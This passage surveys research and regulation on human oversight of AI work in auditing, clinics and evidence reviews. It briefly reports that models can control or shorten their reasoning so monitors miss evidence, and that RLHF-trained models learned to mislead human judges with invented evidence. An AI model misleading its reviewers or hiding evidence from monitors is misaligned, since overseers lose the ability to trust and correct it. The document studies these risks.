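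OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined where these changes come from by measuring how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Models could do more without written reasoning as they got better at predicting text in their initial training, and also with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they wrote. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. If ordinary progress in initial training causes the problem, developers can't avoid it just by being careful in later training.

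The evidence on whether models can control their reasoning text is newer and less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, and that more training after the initial stage made them worse. AISI's December tests found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content, but had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. Those models had been explicitly told to leave the content out, and AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, describes shorter reasoning that often leaves out evidence a monitor needs. The shorter length is a bad sign because *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

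Training may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's output. The paper tests the reward on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through earlier training, and all three improved. However, the reward measures only prediction, and a text that simply states the answer early would also help a reader predict the output.

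Most of this research is about automated monitors that look for misbehaviour, not people who check forms. Its findings are still a reason for professional work to rely on logged actions, source text and executed rules wherever possible, and to evaluate a model's stated reason as an argument rather than trust it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

### How many errors reviewers find

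The earlier calculation for a 22-step record assumed a reviewer who repairs 80% of errors. Experiments with planted errors suggest that unaided reviewers do much worse. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of several papers about randomized trials and sent the papers to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. The reviewers reported an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper, and short training courses made little difference. If a reviewer repaired errors at that rate, 85% of 22-step records would be fully correct, compared with 96% in the earlier calculation and 80% with no reviewer.

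A codified procedure can help the person checking the work as well as the AI system doing it. *Accuracy in Detecting Inadequate Research Reporting by Early Career Peer Reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested this with junior reviewers, who used an online tool based on CONSORT to check trial manuscripts. They detected about 86% of the inadequately reported items, while the journals' usual reviewers detected about 20%. The junior reviewers also raised more false alarms. The comparison favours the tool, because the junior reviewers were asked about every item, while the usual reviewers may have noticed problems and not mentioned them.

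Checking also becomes harder once a system has proposed an answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced chose correctly only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

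### Explanations and sources

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help people notice that a model's answer is wrong. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, with help from a model. The model was either reasonably accurate or deliberately biased to rely on an irrelevant feature such as age. Half the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

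| Change in clinicians' accuracy | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model caused an eleven-point drop. With explanations, the drop was only about two points smaller, and that difference was not statistically significant. These explanations were highlighted images, which are harder to interpret than written steps.

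Wrong written explanations can make people worse at judging whether claims are true. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge whether claims were true. Those who read a model's explanation were right about 74% of the time. Those who read passages from Wikipedia did equally well but took more than twice as long. When the model's explanation was wrong, its readers were right only about 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with about 54% for those who read the passages.

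*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the system's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the system also gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. The last result modestly supports step records, since a long record has more places where a contradiction can show.

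Explanations seem to help more when people can easily check them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI assistant. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify. Adding up the numbers in a flow diagram is a similarly easy check, but deciding whether a paragraph about "likely" bias is convincing takes nearly as much work as judging the bias oneself.

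### Physicians who oversee AMIE

Google's study *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a complete procedure for having physicians check the work of its medical system, AMIE. AMIE had to interview a patient by text without giving a diagnosis or treatment advice, and a second agent screened each message for such advice. AMIE then wrote a SOAP note, a format doctors already know, with sections for the patient's account, the measurable findings, the assessment and the plan. A physician read the note beside the full transcript, edited it, and either approved a message to the patient or asked for a follow-up consultation.

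Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. The 20 overseeing physicians didn't know who or what had written each note, and other physicians rated the results.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
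|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |

When overseers edited AMIE's notes, they improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. The independent physicians approved of the overseer's decision in only half of AMIE's cases, and most often objected that the overseer had not edited the note appropriately. However, interviews and a review of the edits suggested that overseers consistently corrected invented details. They could check those details against the transcript, but had no similar source for checking a diagnosis.

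Editors can easily make work worse if it is already better than their own. Experts' edits improved AUTOFOREST's risk-of-bias ratings, but the tool alone was less accurate than the experts. In the AMIE study, the system's diagnoses were usually already right. Some of the apparent harm from editing may also reflect differences between overseers' and raters' preferences about what belongs in a note.

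Oversight took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. Overseeing AMIE's notes took slightly longer than overseeing notes written by people, probably because AMIE wrote more. Overseers found reviewing and editing tiring, and a common edit was to delete the system's justification for its list of possible diagnoses because it made the note too long.

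Vedadi and colleagues didn't plant errors or test a version without the structured note, so we can't tell from the study how much the format helped. The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model.

### Why longer records can hurt

Checking a step record may take almost as long as doing the assessment. A checker who spends one minute on each of RoB 2's 22 answers needs 22 minutes, while Minozzi and colleagues' raters needed 28 minutes to do the whole assessment themselves. A more detailed record could easily take six minutes longer to check, and checking would then save no time.

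Attention also drops when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, as a baggage screener would. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same happens with text, people checking a system that gets 99% of its steps right will be less attentive than people checking one that gets half of them wrong.

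Detail can also make an obvious mistake harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues showed people a model that predicted apartment prices. Some participants saw exactly how it calculated each price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw the calculation were worse at noticing when the model made a large error on an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

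Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations increased people's confidence in answers even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. A step record with 22 tidy entries probably has the same effect.

Training a model on reviewers' approval can make its errors harder for reviewers to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. After training on human approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Some of its answers contained invented evidence.

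### Designs with measured benefits

Links to sources save people time when they check a text. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), Hennigen, Shen and colleagues had a model link phrases in its text to the table cells they came from, and people verified the text about 20% faster. But links help only if people follow them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, and trusted them less after checking the citations. If an interface shows the quoted passage beside each answer, people can see it without having to click a link.

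*Flags for uncertain steps* help when they mark the steps most likely to need correcting. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) found that people searching for product information spotted wrong figures much more often when colours showed how confident the model was in them. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), a study of 30 programmers, highlighting the words to which the model had given the lowest probability had no benefit, but highlighting the words that a separate model predicted programmers would change helped them work faster. For RoB 2, the equivalent would be to flag answers using a model trained on those that experts have overruled in the past.

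*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI suggestion, for example by having them decide before seeing it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them least. An organization could have people answer first only on the one or two judgements that decide the rating, since doing so for all 22 answers would mean doing the assessment twice.

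*Random sampling* limits how much people have to read. If 5% of records contain an error, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those records. But if checkers notice errors only as often as the *BMJ* reviewers did, their chance of finding one falls to 57%, and they would need to check about 200 records to raise it to 95%. An organization therefore needs to know its checkers' detection rate before choosing a sample size. The sample should also include records that the system did not flag.

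## Use in audit firms, clinics and review organizations

Auditors have long had to record their work so that someone else can check it, and health regulators and review organizations now expect something similar of AI tools. Most of the evidence from these professions is rules, guidance and accounts of practice, which rarely measure whether AI improves the work. The main exception is a network of clinics in Kenya, where researchers have tested one tool twice.

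### What an audit file must show

In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires an audit file to show clearly that the auditors did the work, who did it, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The international standard, ISA 230, has a similar test that also covers significant professional judgements.

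In its explanation of the standard, the PCAOB wrote that auditors should support the checklist steps they have initialled with proper documentation in the working papers. This directly guards against auditors completing the checklist as a formality, provided somebody reads the documentation.

Suppose an audit firm's AI agent compares a client's 1,200 payments to suppliers with the invoices. It reports that 1,188 payments matched, that it resolved the other 12, and that it found no errors. The table compares this short report with a record that would probably pass the test.

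| What the new auditor needs to know | Short report | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Which payments the agent tested | "All 1,200" | The list, its source and a total that agrees with the client's ledger |
| How it matched them | Nothing | The rule: same supplier, same amount, invoice dated before the payment |
| What it found | "1,188 matched" | The invoice number and both amounts for each payment |
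| How it resolved the differences | "Resolved" | The document that explains each difference |
| Who was responsible | Nothing | The auditor who ran the agent, the reviewer, the dates and the agent's version |

The 12 differences need the most attention. For one payment of £18,600, the agent cites two invoices, for £11,200 and £7,400, and anyone can check the sum. Another payment is £35 less than its invoice, which the agent explains as a "bank charge". The new auditor can confirm this if the file includes a bank statement showing a £35 charge. Otherwise the file contains only a plausible reason that the model wrote.

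Even with the fuller record, this procedure can't show whether the client received any goods, because a false invoice would also match its payment. The documentation rule requires only that another auditor can understand the work, which is easier to achieve than making the work correct. A firm could also have an auditor from another team redo a sample of the matches, including a few with planted errors.

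A rule change described in the Federal Register (2024) cut the maximum time for assembling a final audit file from 45 days to 14. Audit firms can meet this deadline more easily if an agent logs each match as it works than if somebody has to reconstruct its work afterwards.

### British guidance on AI in audits

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published guidance on language models and agents in March 2026. In its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC called this the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The guidance explains how firms can meet existing auditing standards and, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out, doesn't create new ones.

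The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes three risks. A tool's output may be wrong. An auditor may misuse a correct output, for example by treating a summary of the leases in a set of contracts as a summary of everything in them. The firm's method may also fail to meet auditing standards, even when the tool works and people use it as intended.

The FRC's advice on fixed procedures resembles the results of the SOP experiments. A detailed workflow written by the designers usually reduces risk more than one the model plans for itself, but it is less flexible. A fixed sequence may be too brittle if it can't return to an earlier step when new information appears, so the FRC suggests adding loops and branches. It recommends dividing complex tasks partly so that people can review the work at the riskiest points. But even if every step produces a sensible result, the whole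 may not achieve its purpose, so the workflow may also need a final check against the original goal.

In the first of the guidance's two invented examples, a tool summarizes a company's board minutes to help auditors identify risks. It gives each section of the minutes an identifier, summarizes each meeting, looks for themes across meetings, and combines the results with citations. The auditor still has to read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate, so the tool may improve the auditor's attention more than it saves time. The imaginary firm considered a more complex system that might make reading the minutes unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough.

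The second example asks for much less checking. A tool chooses which sales contracts an auditor should test for errors in reported revenue:

1. A model extracts terms that may indicate risk, such as refunds or payments that depend on a later event.
2. The model evaluates the terms that need judgement, using a separate prompt for each kind of risk.
3. Code combines the results into a score for each contract.
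4. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

The audit file lists the selected contracts, the signs of risk in each one and the tests the auditor performed. It also explains why the tool was suitable for the engagement. The firm keeps most other documentation about the tool, including its design and test results, in central records. A new auditor can see from the file why the tool selected a contract, but may need the central records to judge how reliable those selections are.

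In this example, nobody has to check each contract's classification, so a contract may never reach the auditor if the model overlooks an important clause. The imaginary firm tests the tool on varied contracts before using it, and tells auditors to watch for signs that it has missed something. The firm also tells the model to ask a person when it is uncertain, and tests this with deliberately ambiguous cases. Reviewing a random sample of the contracts that the tool did not select would check each audit more directly.

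The FRC suggests that a tool could help auditors interpret an output correctly by showing the chain of thought that led to it, with references to the information considered. The references are useful because auditors can look them up, but the chain of thought may not be faithful, so auditors shouldn't treat it as a record of how the tool reached its conclusion.

The FRC's guidance rests on professional judgement rather than measured error rates from real audits. It was not a response to problems identified in audits, according to Barbour (2026), in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, said inspections had not yet caught up with AI use because they run a year behind and because firms at first used AI mainly for office tasks rather than audit procedures. It also said the FRC planned to review later in 2026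 how the eight largest UK firms use generative AI. Until error rates from such reviews are published, nobody outside the firms can tell how often these tools miss something important.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods Penda has tried for putting guidelines into its medical records software.

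Penda's first system, in 2019 and 2020, used decision trees to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines at Penda had risen to over 90%, compared with a national baseline of 40%. Penda was also making other improvements, so the trees may not account for the whole increase. They also covered too few of the situations that clinicians face each day.

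The second, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the clinician's work. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person checks the AI system. The prompt contains a summary of relevant clinical guidelines, information about Penda's clinics, definitions of each kind of problem, and examples of how serious each is. When the clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow is advice the clinician can choose to open, and red is a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes the final decision.

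Penda had to decide how strictly to apply the guidelines. It made missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, a reason for a red alert. But early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians couldn't realistically fill during a normal visit. Those alerts were reasonable but too frequent, so Penda relaxed the threshold. The summary and these thresholds make AI Consult a local interpretation of the guidelines, and someone at Penda has to keep it current.

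Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult, which used GPT-4o, now an old model. Independent physicians then rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18, and one fewer with a treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, about a third of visits had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error.

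The raters saw only the written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Access to the tool alone did little to change what clinicians did. The software also ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could compare the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert in both groups. In the first month, the share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. It fell substantially after Penda coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues.

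### A trial that followed the patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult helped patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. A panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures, without knowing which group the clinician was in.

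| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients with fever who had antibiotics prescribed | 76% | 79% |
| Antimalarial prescriptions with a malaria test | 26 of 30 | 23 of 29 |
| New hypertension patients who started treatment | 17.4% | 23.5% |

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI Consult. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

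The panel also reviewed 2,000 records and gave better ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult. But the trial found no significant improvement in the specific practices in the last three rows of the table. Some of these groups were small, so this doesn't prove that the tool had no effect on those practices. But the results show why a general quality rating is a poor substitute for checking whether clinicians carried out particular guideline steps.

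Clinicians often failed to act on good warnings, a problem that a more accurate model wouldn't solve by itself. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

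Individual accounts are more favourable. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her identify a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A single case doesn't show how often the tool helps. Before the trial's results came out, Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that the earlier findings had already changed the standard of care expected there, and that Penda probably wouldn't want clinicians to work completely without the tool.

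### The FDA's rule on reviewable recommendations

In the United States, a tool that lets clinicians check its advice may avoid regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart traces. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions rather than replace them. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

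The current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced a version published earlier that month. To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the information the software needs, and how to obtain it;
- a plain-language account of how developers built and tested the software, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
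- the relevant facts about the patient, including any that are missing or unexpected.

Clinicians should also have access to the sources, for example a guideline with its date or version. A tool like AI Consult, which returns a reason and a suggested action, might therefore need to identify the guideline behind its advice. The FDA warns against giving clinicians too much information and suggests putting the most important details first. These recommendations are not legally binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

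Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. In one of its examples, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that recommends either conservative care or seeing a surgeon for patients with chronic low back pain, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Similar software for acute back pain after an injury remains a device, because the patient may need immediate treatment. Software that fails a condition can still reach the market, but under the FDA's rules for devices.

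This gives developers a good commercial reason to use a written guideline and show how it applies to the patient. A rule executor fits the condition well because it can display the patient's facts beside the rule that produced the recommendation. A language model can also write a clear explanation, but the four recommendations for developers don't include testing whether that explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

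The rule also concerns what clinicians can do, which may differ from what they do in practice. The FDA acknowledges that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, and says some developers may need to test whether their software allows independent review. AMIE's overseers made some diagnoses worse even though they had the full transcript, so developers should include wrong recommendations in such tests and count how many the clinicians catch.

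### AI in evidence reviews

In November 2025, Cochrane and three other organizations that set standards for evidence reviews jointly published *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). Under this statement, AI needs human oversight, and reviewers should report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements. The reviewers remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. According to a library summary, NYMC's *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, they must also show that AI will not compromise the review.

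The joint position requires human oversight, so unchecked screening by software would not meet it, even though such screening satisfies PRISMA as long as reviewers disclose it.

The organizations also support the aims of RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations for reviewers, developers and others. Under the joint position, reviewers have to justify each use of AI, and the main points don't list steps that software may take over. The quality of the evidence about a tool is therefore very important. How much testing is enough was still under discussion when two RAISE contributors, Thomas and Hair, presented *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. Another presentation, by Flemyng, Lenkewitz and colleagues, covered the information reviewers should demand from developers before using a tool.

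*GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026) gives more specific advice for software engineering reviews. It accepts AI help with repetitive screening, but says reviewers should use AI only to check human work when synthesizing qualitative findings, assessing risk of bias or judging the strength of the evidence. One reason is that software engineering has no agreed appraisal tools for many of its study types, so nobody can consistently measure how well AI assesses bias in those studies. This reason applies less to medicine, which has RoB 2 for randomized trials.

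For complicated tasks, Kitchenham and colleagues want reviewers to define each subtask, its input, and how they will compare its output with human work. A checkable step record has similar requirements. Kitchenham and colleagues also want reviewers to report how much human effort the tool required, which would show whether it saved any time once its work was checked.

Most studies that a search finds are irrelevant, so accuracy is as misleading for screening as it is for risk-of-bias ratings. Kitchenham and colleagues instead recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares a tool's decisions with the correct ones:

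MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of relevant studies that the tool kept, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of irrelevant studies that it rejected, and FP is the number it kept. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose a search finds 1,000 studies, of which 20 are relevant.

| Tool | Relevant studies kept | Irrelevant studies kept | Accuracy | MCC |
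|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98% | 0 by convention |
| Strict | 10 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 98% | 0.49 |
| Cautious | 19 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 95% | 0.50 |

The MCC identifies the useless program but gives the other two similar scores, even though the strict tool rejects half the relevant studies. A reviewer can remove an irrelevant study later but may never find a relevant one that the tool rejected. Kitchenham and colleagues therefore also recommend a weighted MCC that penalizes missed studies more heavily.

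Another weakness of tests on published reviews is that the model may have seen the answers during training. Kitchenham and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 papers that tested language models on study selection. Among the papers that used published reviews, only one reported using reviews that could not have been in the model's training data. Earlier exposure could also have helped otto-SR reproduce published Cochrane reviews. Testing a tool during a new review reduces this risk, since the answers don't exist yet.

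Results can also go out of date without warning. Kitchenham and colleagues point out that a company may change a model's hidden instructions or filters without announcing it or changing the version number. The FRC suggests that audit firms consider retesting a tool after an update that materially changes its performance.

Ought's published tests of the placebo task gave much of the information a reviewer would need, but only for a 2022 model, so anyone relying on Elicit for a review now would need comparable results for the current version.
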